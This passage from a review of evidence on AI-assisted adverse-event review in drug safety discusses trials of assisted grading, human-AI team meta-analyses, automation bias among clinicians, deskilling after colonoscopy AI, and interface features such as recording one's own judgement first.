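The apparent speedup from assistance depends heavily on the baseline. In an earlier field study by the same team, two coordinators using the program averaged 161 seconds per note, 3.7 times as fast as the estimated 600 seconds by hand. In the trial, where the researchers measured both methods, assisted review was less than twice as fast as manual review. Practice may explain part of the difference, since the two coordinators used the program for three months.

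Accuracy improved less clearly. Assistance raised the odds of getting all six current grades right by 45%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1% to 108%, and about three-quarters of assisted notes still had at least one wrong grade. Eight people had better overall grading accuracy with assistance, six did worse and two did the same. The result for attribution was much stronger, with all 16 people in that analysis improving. A suggestion may help more when the reviewer can check it against a sentence in the note than when they must judge whether a hospital stay makes a reaction grade 2 or grade 3.

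The table's last two rows use Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With assistance, reviewers agreed on grades much more, but their accuracy rose by less than five percentage points. About one in five assisted grades was still wrong, yet the reviewers nearly always chose similar grades, so they must have shared many of their errors. The more obvious explanation is that they saw the same suggestions, though the reference grades for some notes may also have been wrong. In the field study, the two coordinators' grades also matched the model's (mean kappa 0.89) more closely than they matched each other's (0.80).

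Gallifant and colleagues recognise this problem. They think the reviewers probably anchored on the model's suggestions, starting from the suggested answer and not moving far from it. They say the trial could not distinguish better consistency from automation complacency. The difference matters to a safety department because a disagreement between two reviewers draws attention to a doubtful case, and a rule can escalate it, but no such rule will catch an error that both reviewers have accepted.

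The trial may also have tested the software under favourable conditions. Its 20 notes came from the collection that the researchers had used to develop and evaluate the software. When they ran the software silently on 884 new notes over three months in 2025, its performance fell, and its grades matched a human reviewer's in only 62% of notes. In routine use, reviewers would therefore probably see more wrong suggestions than the trial's participants did.

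### Safety literature and other hospital records

*Validation of a Natural Language Machine Learning Model for Safety Literature Surveillance* (Park, Djelassi and colleagues, 2024), a study of literature screening at the drug company AstraZeneca, compared the model with human teams working in parallel. It did not test people using the model's output, though CIOMS cites it as an example of testing whether people and software together outperform a fully manual process.

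The model selected articles for safety review. Park and colleagues chose recall as the main measure because a missed article could hide a safety signal. The model's recall was comparable to the human teams', and AstraZeneca accepted the model only for products where the researchers had shown non-inferiority, meaning that the model was not worse than the manual process by more than a margin set in advance. The study's strength is its real working conditions, but AstraZeneca funded it and employed all its authors. The study supports letting the model do some of the screening but doesn't show that reviewers find more with the model than without it.

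There is even less evidence on individual case reports. In the CIOMS report's four-person test, pre-filled fields saved time, but the report does not give the number of errors left in finished cases.

*Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* compared assisted and manual extraction of facts such as smoking history and earlier operations from hospital records. The study did not concern adverse events, but it suggests why assistance might help with extraction. Assisted review was faster and at least as accurate. The two methods performed similarly on prominent facts, such as the type of bowel disease, but assisted review did better on facts that are easy to overlook, such as a family history of cancer. The researchers suggest that a person reading many notes under time pressure may stop at the first plausible answer or miss a mention entirely.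 Software that shows the reviewer the relevant passage reduces the need to search. A second medicine mentioned on page three of a letter is also easy to overlook, so assistance could help there too, provided that the software finds it.

### Why a good model does not guarantee a good team

CIOMS says that when software supports a human decision, the performance that matters is that of the person and the software together. A short calculation shows why. Let *s* be the software's sensitivity, *k* the share of its correct findings that the reviewer accepts, and *r* the share of its missed events that the reviewer finds anyway. Then

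team sensitivity = (s × k) + [(1 − s) × r]

Testing the software alone measures only *s*, the share of adverse reactions it finds. Lu and colleagues report 0.82 for the software and 0.91 for the reviewers it assisted. If both figures applied to the same patients, the reviewers might have accepted every correct finding and caught half of the reactions the software missed. Or they might have wrongly rejected 5% of the correct findings and caught 73% of the missed reactions, which would also give 0.91.

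The difference would appear if the software got worse. Suppose a new style of hospital note reduced the software's sensitivity to 0.60 and the reviewers behaved as before. Reviewers who recover half of the reactions it misses would find 80% of all reactions, about the same as the unassisted pair in the study. Those who recover 73% would find 86%. A department can't tell which kind of reviewer it has unless someone reports results separately for the cases the software got wrong. That includes false alarms, for which the report should show how many the reviewer rejects.

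A sound test would compare the reviewer alone, the software alone and the two together on similar cases. Each reviewer should work both with and without assistance, as in Gallifant and colleagues' trial, but on different cases, so that they don't remember the answers. The program should record how long each review takes. Several experts who haven't seen the software's output should set the reference answers, and the analysis should treat both the reviewers and the cases as samples from larger groups.

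The test also needs enough software errors. Software with a sensitivity of 0.82 would miss only 18 of 100 true events. If a reviewer finds nine of those, the estimated recovery rate is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 26% to 74%. Researchers can use a much larger set or deliberately include more errors, as experiments on over-reliance do. If they add errors, they should report results for right and wrong suggestions separately, because too many mistakes may make reviewers more wary.

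CIOMS found only limited experience with tests of AI-assisted review in drug safety and gives several reasons why they are difficult. For example, reviewers vary in skill and in how they like to work, so a test with a few people may not represent a department. CIOMS recommends that test participants have the same qualifications as the system's intended users. On that basis, a trial of research coordinators can't establish whether safety physicians benefit.

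In signal detection, developers can test software on reactions that regulators have already confirmed, but experienced safety scientists will recognise those reactions and can't judge the old reports as if the answer were unknown. Reference answers are also hard to set if the aim is for the human-AI team to outperform unaided experts, because those experts usually supply the answers.

Even a well-designed test of one reviewer with one program covers only part of a safety department's work. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (2026), an audit of research on human-AI teams, found that researchers often use "team" to mean a single person with an AI system. Such experiments can show how much a person relies on the system's advice but not how several people coordinate when using it. In a drug company, a case processor may accept a wrong start date, and the physician may then trust it because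 a colleague has checked it. None of the comparisons described here followed an error from one reviewer to the next.

### What experiments in other fields show

Other fields have many more experiments. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 of them, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well the person alone, the AI alone and the two together performed on a task, with tasks ranging from medical diagnosis to spotting fake hotel reviews.

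To compare such different tasks, they used Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in units of standard deviation:

g = J × (team's mean score − comparison mean) / pooled standard deviation

The factor *J* is slightly below 1 and corrects for small samples. A positive g means the team did better. Compared with people working alone, teams had a g of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), a fairly large gain that the researchers call human augmentation. Compared with the better of the person or the AI working alone, teams had a g of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). On average, the experiments did not show human-AI synergy, which would require the team to beat both.

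The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, as when a reviewer marks an event serious or non-serious. Teams outperformed both the person and the AI working alone when the person was better at the task (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Two tasks from an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which the meta-analysis included, show this pattern. The AI alone was right 73% of the time in each task. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. In detecting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at recognising when the AI is wrong.

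If that explanation is right, a senior safety physician may gain more overall accuracy from the same tool than a new case processor does. Lu and colleagues' result would count as synergy if the software's score applied to the same patients, since the assisted pair scored higher than both the unassisted pair and the software. That would be unusual for a decision task but possible, because the experiments varied greatly.

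The right comparison depends on what the safety department is deciding. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the human-AI team with a person alone makes sense when legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. Such reasons apply to much of the medical review of serious cases. For routine coding, where a company might let the software run by itself, the company should also check whether a reviewer's changes introduce more errors than they correct.

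*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) found mixed results in another clinical task, marking arousals (brief interruptions of sleep). Specialists working with AI typically did no better than the AI alone at marking individual arousals, but those who used a transparent version of the AI as a quality-control step often beat the AI alone on the total counts that clinicians use. The specialists also differed widely in how far they followed the AI, which is another reason to distrust a test with two people in each group.

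Later work has both questioned and supported the 2024 findings. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, points out that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have meant that newer systems were easier to work with. However, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern in a later and almost entirely different set of experiments on generative AI. Teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35).

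The new analysis is much larger, with 1,955 results from 420 papers, but only 171 of those results included a measurement of the AI alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers with little human involvement. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check, not a formal test of reliability. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but this finding was exploratory, and other features of those experiments may explain it. In drug safety, a comparable arrangement would have software search the record for dates and test results while a physician judges what they mean.

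*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a published reply to the 2024 meta-analysis, argues that the experiments gave people too little chance to learn. It re-examined all 74 papers in the meta-analysis and found that participants in most of them got no feedback on whether their answers were right. Without feedback, a person has little basis for learning when to trust the AI. Experiments that gave feedback tended to show better team performance, and those that combined it with explanations from the AI showed synergy. The researchers call the evidence tentative because they compared existing studies that also differed in other ways.

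Drug-safety reviewers get useful feedback on only some of their work. A quality checker can tell a case processor the next day that a start date was wrong, but a physician who judges that a medicine possibly caused a patient's liver injury may never find out whether it did.

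## How far do clinicians over-rely on automated advice?

The two closest comparisons in adverse-event review did not show how reviewers performed when the software was wrong. Researchers in other clinical fields have tested this, often by planting errors in the advice and counting how many clinicians follow them. In the experiments that also tested clinicians without advice, they performed worse with wrong advice than with none. Experience helped, but even very experienced clinicians followed much of the wrong advice. The participants were medical students, radiologists, pathologists and other physicians who were not reviewing adverse events, so a drug-safety department can't assume its reviewers would have the same error rates.

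### Bias, complacency and two kinds of error

Over-reliance covers two overlapping habits. Automation bias means using automated advice in place of one's own search for evidence, as when a case processor sees "non-serious" beside a case and so never looks in the letter for a hospital admission. The effect is reportedly strongest when the machine labels a case normal (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019, *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*). Automation complacency means checking a system less because it is usually right, as when the case processor stops opening letters altogether because the software made no mistakes last month.

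Either habit can lead to an error of commission, acting on wrong advice, such as accepting 6 April as the date the man with liver injury started his antifungal. An error of omission is missing something because the software didn't point it out, such as a second medicine on page three of a letter. Omissions are harder for a second reader to find because the form contains no wrong entry to compare with the letter.

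Researchers use the terms "automation bias" and "complacency" inconsistently. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, count errors involving either wrong or missing advice as automation bias. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency.

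### Why reliable software gets less checking

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) give the best-known explanation in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They reviewed experiments on both habits and traced them to how people divide limited attention among tasks. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one. If the software has been right about the last 200 cases, checking the next one will probably achieve nothing, while an overdue case in another queue certainly needs work, so the reviewer spends less time checking. Because failures are rare, nothing prompts the reviewer to check more again. Challen and colleagues add that people are least likely to catch errors at the end of a shift.

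Lyell and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which some people followed wrong advice even after opening all the information they needed to reject it, a failure of attention known as "looking but not seeing". An audit record showing that a pharmacist opened the letter therefore can't rule out automation bias.

More accurate software can make the remaining errors harder to catch. Lyell and colleagues cite research in which highly accurate automation increased over-reliance.

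Alberdi and colleagues (2009) doubt that complacency always explains these errors, and argue that they may often come from complex decisions under uncertainty. In the earlier example of 10,000 records, 2% contained the event, but only about 0.2% of the screened-out records did (one in 467). A reviewer who checks screened-out records less closely is therefore responding to real information. The mistake is to treat that small chance as zero, or to keep trusting the software after its performance has changed.

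*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, but some were told it came from an AI system and others that it came from a human expert. Diagnostic accuracy fell by a similar amount in both groups. If the same is true in a safety department, a physician may trust a case processor's wrong entry as readily as one from the software.

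### Students with right and wrong prescribing alerts

Lyell and colleagues asked 120 medical students in their last two years of study to prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated system. Each patient's list of medicines included one that was clearly unsafe for that patient. For three patients, the system gave no alerts. For another three, it warned about the unsafe medicine, and for the remaining three, it missed the unsafe medicine and warned about a safe one. The students could open a standard drug reference at any time. The researchers had told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and to always double-check.

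| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Missed the unsafe medicine (omission) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out a safe medicine (commission) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts prevented most of the omissions. When the alerts were incorrect, the students missed the unsafe medicine 28.7 percentage points more often than with no alerts, and most of the students withheld a medicine the patient needed.

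The omissions are hard to interpret because the missing warning and the false one always came together. A student who removed the flagged medicine may have thought they had found the problem and stopped looking, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm a missing alert does by itself. The alerts were also wrong in half of the scenarios that had them, and the participants were students treating imaginary patients. Lyell and colleagues say the results can't establish the true rate of over-reliance in clinical practice.

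Longer medicine lists and interruptions made no clear difference to over-reliance. This doesn't fit well with the attention account, which predicts more over-reliance when tasks compete. However, the long lists may not have been much harder, since even without alerts the students missed nearly half of the unsafe medicines on both short and long lists. Interruptions may also have been easy to recover from, because students could still see their half-finished orders on the screen.

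### Radiologists and pathologists

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the image looks. The radiologists saw suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

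Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the automated suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was.

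Nobody read these mammograms without suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many of the 12 the radiologists would have got right alone. Sánchez also points out that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use.

An eye-tracking study in Sánchez's review did include an unaided comparison. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. This is a clearer example of the omission error than the prescribing experiment provides, though the study was small and its test set contained unusually many AI errors.

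Two newer pathology studies give much lower figures, mainly because they count differently. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, then saw the AI's estimate. The study reports an automation bias rate of about 7%, because in 38 of 560 assessments the expert gave up a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one. But the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right. Experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold only 67 times, and 38 of those changes made the answer worse while 29 made it better. Time pressure did not affect how often experts gave up a correct judgement for a wrong one, although the resulting errors seemed larger under time pressure.

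The other study, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), is a crossover trial of lung pathology software. The software's developers report that pathologists made an error by adopting the AI's wrong answer in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. The AI was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so pathologists adopted its wrong answer 10% of the time. A hospital can use the 0.2% rate to estimate how much harm to expect while the software performs this well, but the 10% rate is a better guide to what would happen if the software got worse.

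Evidence from ordinary patient care is scarcer. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease consultation, cites a study of computer-read electrocardiograms that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and anticoagulants in 10% of cases.

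### Physicians and language models

Language models give advice in fluent text, as they would when summarizing an adverse-event case. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

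The physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages cover all six cases, but only three had planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the flawed group scored about 28 points lower on the cases with errors.

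The trial compared bad AI advice with good AI advice, so it doesn't show how either compares with no advice. Training did not fully protect these physicians from being misled by bad advice, but it may still have helped. The trial can't rule this out because it had no untrained group. The team's newer trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested on-screen accuracy cues as a way to reduce automation bias.

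*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that resembles case review more closely, because participants checked text against written sources. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 written questions. They then saw answers from a system called CORA, along with the passages it cited. They judged whether the passages supported CORA's answers and could change their own answers.

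The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's answers. Of their 736 answers, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and these were real errors rather than planted ones. In those 92, the physicians were right 48 times (52%) before they saw its answer and 31 times (34%) afterwards. In the other 644, where CORA was right, their accuracy rose from 73% to 90%.

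The citations made wrong answers more persuasive. Physicians who had initially been right gave up their answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a cited passage supported CORA's wrong answer, and in 2 of 25 when they saw no support. The citations may not have caused the whole difference, since a physician already persuaded by the answer might have read the passage more generously.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports a similar finding from a larger simulated study of 223 health professionals. Wrong AI recommendations reduced their diagnostic accuracy significantly below their baseline.

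### Rejecting correct advice

Clinicians also lose accuracy by ignoring software that is right. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, physicians who were wrong when CORA was right kept their answer in 61 of 171 cases (36%). Of the 128 wrong final answers, 67 were to questions that CORA had answered correctly. If the physicians had accepted every CORA answer, they would have scored 87.5%, about five points higher than they did.

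Some students in Lyell and colleagues' study overrode correct alerts about unsafe medicines. Some reasoned that the patient regularly took the medicine or that it treated the patient's condition, which could be true without making the medicine safe.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. According to Sánchez, physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. They may also have asked poor questions and never seen the model's best answers. The trial did not test either explanation.

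In adverse-event work, the same reviewer could reject correct flags and also trust the software too much when it flags nothing. In the example of 10,000 records, nearly three in four flags were false alarms, so a reviewer would get used to rejecting them and might dismiss a true reaction. If the department counts only the wrong suggestions that people accept, it may push them towards rejecting too many, so it also needs to count the correct suggestions they reject.

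### How many errors remain after review

Let *e* be the share of cases in which the software is wrong and *c* the share of those errors that reviewers catch. Then

errors remaining = e × (1 − c)

If the software errs in 5% of cases and reviewers catch 80% of those errors, 1% of all cases remain wrong. If reviewers catch only 25%, 3.75% remain wrong. A company with 10,000 reports a month would then have 375 faulty cases a month instead of 100.

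A catch rate of 25% may sound pessimistic, but several experiments found rates close to it:

| Participants | What the software got wrong | Right despite the error | Right without the software |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Medical students (Lyell and colleagues) | Missed an unsafe medicine | 22% | 51% |
| Medical students (Lyell and colleagues) | Warned about a safe medicine | 36% | 93% |
| Inexperienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | Suggested the wrong category | 20% | Not measured |
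| Very experienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | Suggested the wrong category | 46% | Not measured |
| Breast-screening readers (eye-tracking study in Sánchez) | Missed a cancer | 39% | 71% |
| Dermatology physicians (Chanda and colleagues) | Gave a wrong answer | 34% | 52% |

Clinicians can catch a much higher share of errors. Those who read the electrocardiograms were treating real patients, and they rejected about three-quarters of the wrong diagnoses. The experiments used different tasks and different kinds of error, so an average of the results in the table would be meaningless.

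The last column shows why a department can't estimate *c* from how well its reviewers perform without the software: the software's answer influences theirs. The breast-screening readers would have missed 29% of the cancers the AI missed if they had worked without it, but they missed 61% when they worked with it.

The same cases also tend to be difficult for both people and software. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study answered 71% of questions correctly before they saw CORA's answers. At that rate, they would have made about 27 errors on the 92 questions that CORA got wrong. They actually made 44, because those questions were harder for them too, and 61 after they saw CORA's answers. Shared difficulty therefore accounted for 17 of the extra errors and the advice for another 17. In the antifungal case, the line about a repeat prescription could just as easily lead a tired pharmacist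 to make the same error as the software.

The share of errors that reviewers catch can also fall as the software improves. Suppose a new version reduces the error rate from 5% to 2%, and reviewers who used to catch 80% of errors now catch 40% because they see so few. Then 1.2% of cases contain an error after review, up from 1% before the upgrade.

Reviewers also sometimes introduce errors. If they catch 25% of the errors in the first example but wrongly change 1% of the correct cases, the final error rate is about 4.7%, only slightly below the software's own 5%.

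Adding a second reviewer helps less than it would if the two worked independently. The second person usually sees a form that a colleague has already approved, and physicians followed wrong advice from a human expert about as readily as wrong advice from an AI. If each reviewer independently caught 25% of errors, the second would reduce the 3.75% error rate left after the first review to about 2.8%.

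### Do clinicians lose skill when software helps them?

Reviewers who come to depend on software may also do worse when it isn't available. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four centres in Poland introduced AI that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. They then used the AI on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done on AI-free days in the three months after.

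The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. It fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

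The study was a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. When the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower after AI exposure. However, they did not know the reason for the colonoscopy in more than a third of patients, and they could not adjust for every possible difference between the two periods.

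The centres also seem to have been much busier in the second period. The analysis includes 795 colonoscopies from the first period and 1,382 from the second, counting those done both with and without AI, even though the researchers left out the first 100 at each centre after the AI arrived. Doctors with more patients to examine may find fewer adenomas for reasons unrelated to AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone had reduced the doctors' skill.

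Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have got used to waiting for a marker on the screen and searched less actively on days without AI, a habit they might drop within weeks. Budzyń and colleagues did not test the doctors' ability separately or follow them for longer. The doctors found almost the same average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, in both periods (0.062 and 0.063 per examination), and the fall in the average number of all adenomas was not statistically significant.

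*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a different colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, by contrast interprets that study as a sign that doctors learn from working with AI. On present evidence, a safety department should treat loss of skill as a plausible risk that it can monitor, for example by having reviewers process some cases without suggestions. New staff may need this most, because someone who has only corrected pre-filled forms may never have learned to build a case from a letter.

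### What carries over to adverse-event review

Clinicians reviewing adverse events probably also tend to follow wrong advice, because this tendency has appeared in students and specialists and with images, alerts and text. The closest trial in adverse-event review, in which 17 research staff graded immune reactions, gives some further support. When the staff saw the same suggestions, their grades became much more alike but only slightly more accurate, and the researchers suspected anchoring. The size of the effect is much less certain, because adverse-event review differs from these experiments in ways that could raise or lower it.

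Errors should be easier to catch in written records than in scans, because a case processor can often find a sentence that settles the question, while a radiologist who doubts a suggestion can only re-examine the same ambiguous image. But the processor has to look for that sentence, and according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to check. Over-reliance may therefore be modest for a patient's age, which takes seconds to verify, and greater for an alternative cause of the event, which may require reading the whole history.

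Case processors also work in batches, and the suggestions they review contain far fewer errors than those in most of the experiments. At the correction rate in CIOMS's example of pre-filled fields, someone who processed 15 cases a day would see about 1,000 suggested values and correct about 35. In the experiments, CORA was wrong in one decision in eight, and the prescribing alerts were wrong in half of the scenarios that included them. Frequent errors can make people wary, so case processors might check less than the participants in those experiments. However, they work on real cases under inspection, and a colleague may question a mistake.

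An endoscopist may learn from a biopsy soon after the procedure whether a growth was an adenoma. Safety physicians rarely get such feedback on causality, so they have less chance to learn when to trust the software.

Causality assessments raise a further difficulty because the right answer is often unknown. Lyell and colleagues chose medicines that were unambiguously unsafe, so they could count every error. When experts disagree as often as the FDA's adjudicators did, an assessment that matches the software's could reflect over-reliance or an ordinary difference of opinion. A department could still measure how much the software's suggestion influences its physicians by giving them all the same test cases and randomly assigning half to see "possible" and half to see "probable". If those shown "probable" rate a causal link as more likely than the others do, the suggestion has influenced the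 assessments, even though nobody knows which are right.

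## Which interface features reduce over-reliance?

Asking reviewers to record their own answer before they see the software's has the best experimental support, but the effect is modest. People who answer first follow the software's advice less often, whether it is right or wrong. Explanations can help people use good advice but have not reliably protected them from bad advice. The experiments involved radiology, diagnosis and, in one case, choosing food, so we can only infer how the results apply to adverse-event surveillance.

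### Recording one's own judgement first

A case processor who sees the software's answer, "non-serious", before opening the letter will probably read the letter with that answer in mind. If she has to answer first, she must search the letter herself, and she can then compare her answer with the software's.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of showing AI answers to 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded provisional answers before seeing the AI's, and could then revise them. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported that finding 71% of the time, against 65% for those who answered first. The difference was significant only at the study's lenient threshold of 0.1 (p = 0.07).

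The researchers also separately analyzed findings on which they expected radiologists to disagree least, where the reference answers are most reliable. Radiologists who answered first were right more often than the other group when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) but less often when it was right (94% against 96%). Across all findings, the two groups were about equally accurate (90% and 91%), and the AI alone scored 94%.

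After seeing the AI's answers, the eight radiologists who had answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that differed from the AI's. Answering first had protected them from some of the AI's errors, but it also limited how much the AI could help them correct their own. They rated the AI less useful than the other group did. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, although individual radiologists varied so much that the study could have missed a small difference.

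Answering before seeing the AI's output made almost no difference for findings that need immediate care. When the AI flagged these findings, the two groups reported them 67% and 65% of the time. Fogliato and colleagues decided on this analysis after seeing their main results, so it is only suggestive. If the pattern holds in drug safety, answering first may matter less for a reported death than for a vague symptom.

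A newer trial with physicians gives less support to answering first. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomized 70 US physicians to see a customized GPT-4's analysis of written cases either before or after giving their own answers. Those who saw the analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. Answering first took an average of 57 seconds longer per case, which could also be due to chance, or 92 seconds longer when the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions.

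The physicians who answered first scored 75% before they saw the model's analysis and, unlike the radiologists, used it to improve. The model's written comparison of the two sets of answers may have helped, and the model was also much better at the task than they were. The trial shows that physicians can benefit from good advice in either order. It provides little evidence on whether either order protects them from bad advice, because it did not report separately on cases where the model was wrong.

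*From Tool to Teammate* also found that physicians' answers can influence the model's. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the program along with the case, and the researchers had instructed the model to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them, and 3% of the time when it had not. A safety department should therefore run the software and store its answer before the reviewer begins. Otherwise the software may repeat the reviewer's opinion, and their agreement would be useless as a check.

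*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026) found that clinicians rarely abandoned a correct first answer after seeing the AI's suggestions. Their top three diagnoses included the right one in 57.5% of answers with AI and 37.2% without it. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%, so clinicians again missed much of the available benefit.

On an adverse-event screen, the system would leave the seriousness field blank for the reviewer to fill in. Leaving the patient's age blank too would waste time, because the reviewer can check a suggested age against the letter in seconds.

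### Steps that force deliberate thought

Answering first is one of several cognitive forcing functions, which are steps that stop users from quickly accepting advice and make them think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) compared three of them in an online experiment with 199 members of the public. Participants saw a picture of a meal, identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it.

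| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing step |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing steps reduced the number of people who followed the AI's wrong advice by a quarter, but participants still did much worse on questions where the AI was wrong than people who had no AI. The three steps did not differ detectably. Participants found the designs with forcing steps more complex. Participants who trusted the AI more, or were keener to use it, tended to do worse when it was wrong, so reviewers' preferences are a poor basis for choosing a department's screen.

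Judging meal pictures is very different from reviewing case reports, and a paid online volunteer has less reason to be careful than a pharmacist whose work an inspector may read. Forcing steps also take time. A 30-second wait for each of the roughly 69 values in the GPT-4 workflow that CIOMS describes would add about 35 minutes to a case that takes about 31. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give to language models, warns that forcing steps may even worsen automation bias in some settings. It also mentions alert fatigue among physicians, and reviewers would soon get used to dismissing a box that asks "Are you sure?"

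A better step for adverse-event review would require information found only in the source. In the antifungal case, the pharmacist could be required to click the sentence showing when the man took his first tablet. "Prescribed 6 April" doesn't show that, so she would have to keep looking and would find the 2 March date. Nobody has shown that this works for case reports, but unlike a timer, it would make her check the relevant part of the source.

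### Explanations and quoted sources

An explanation should help a reviewer notice bad reasoning. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* with 457 US hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing failure. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from a standard model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of them also saw heatmaps showing which areas of the chest X-ray had influenced the prediction.

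Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heatmaps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heatmaps. The heatmaps recovered an estimated 2.3 points of that loss, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have lowered accuracy slightly further or undone more than half of the loss.

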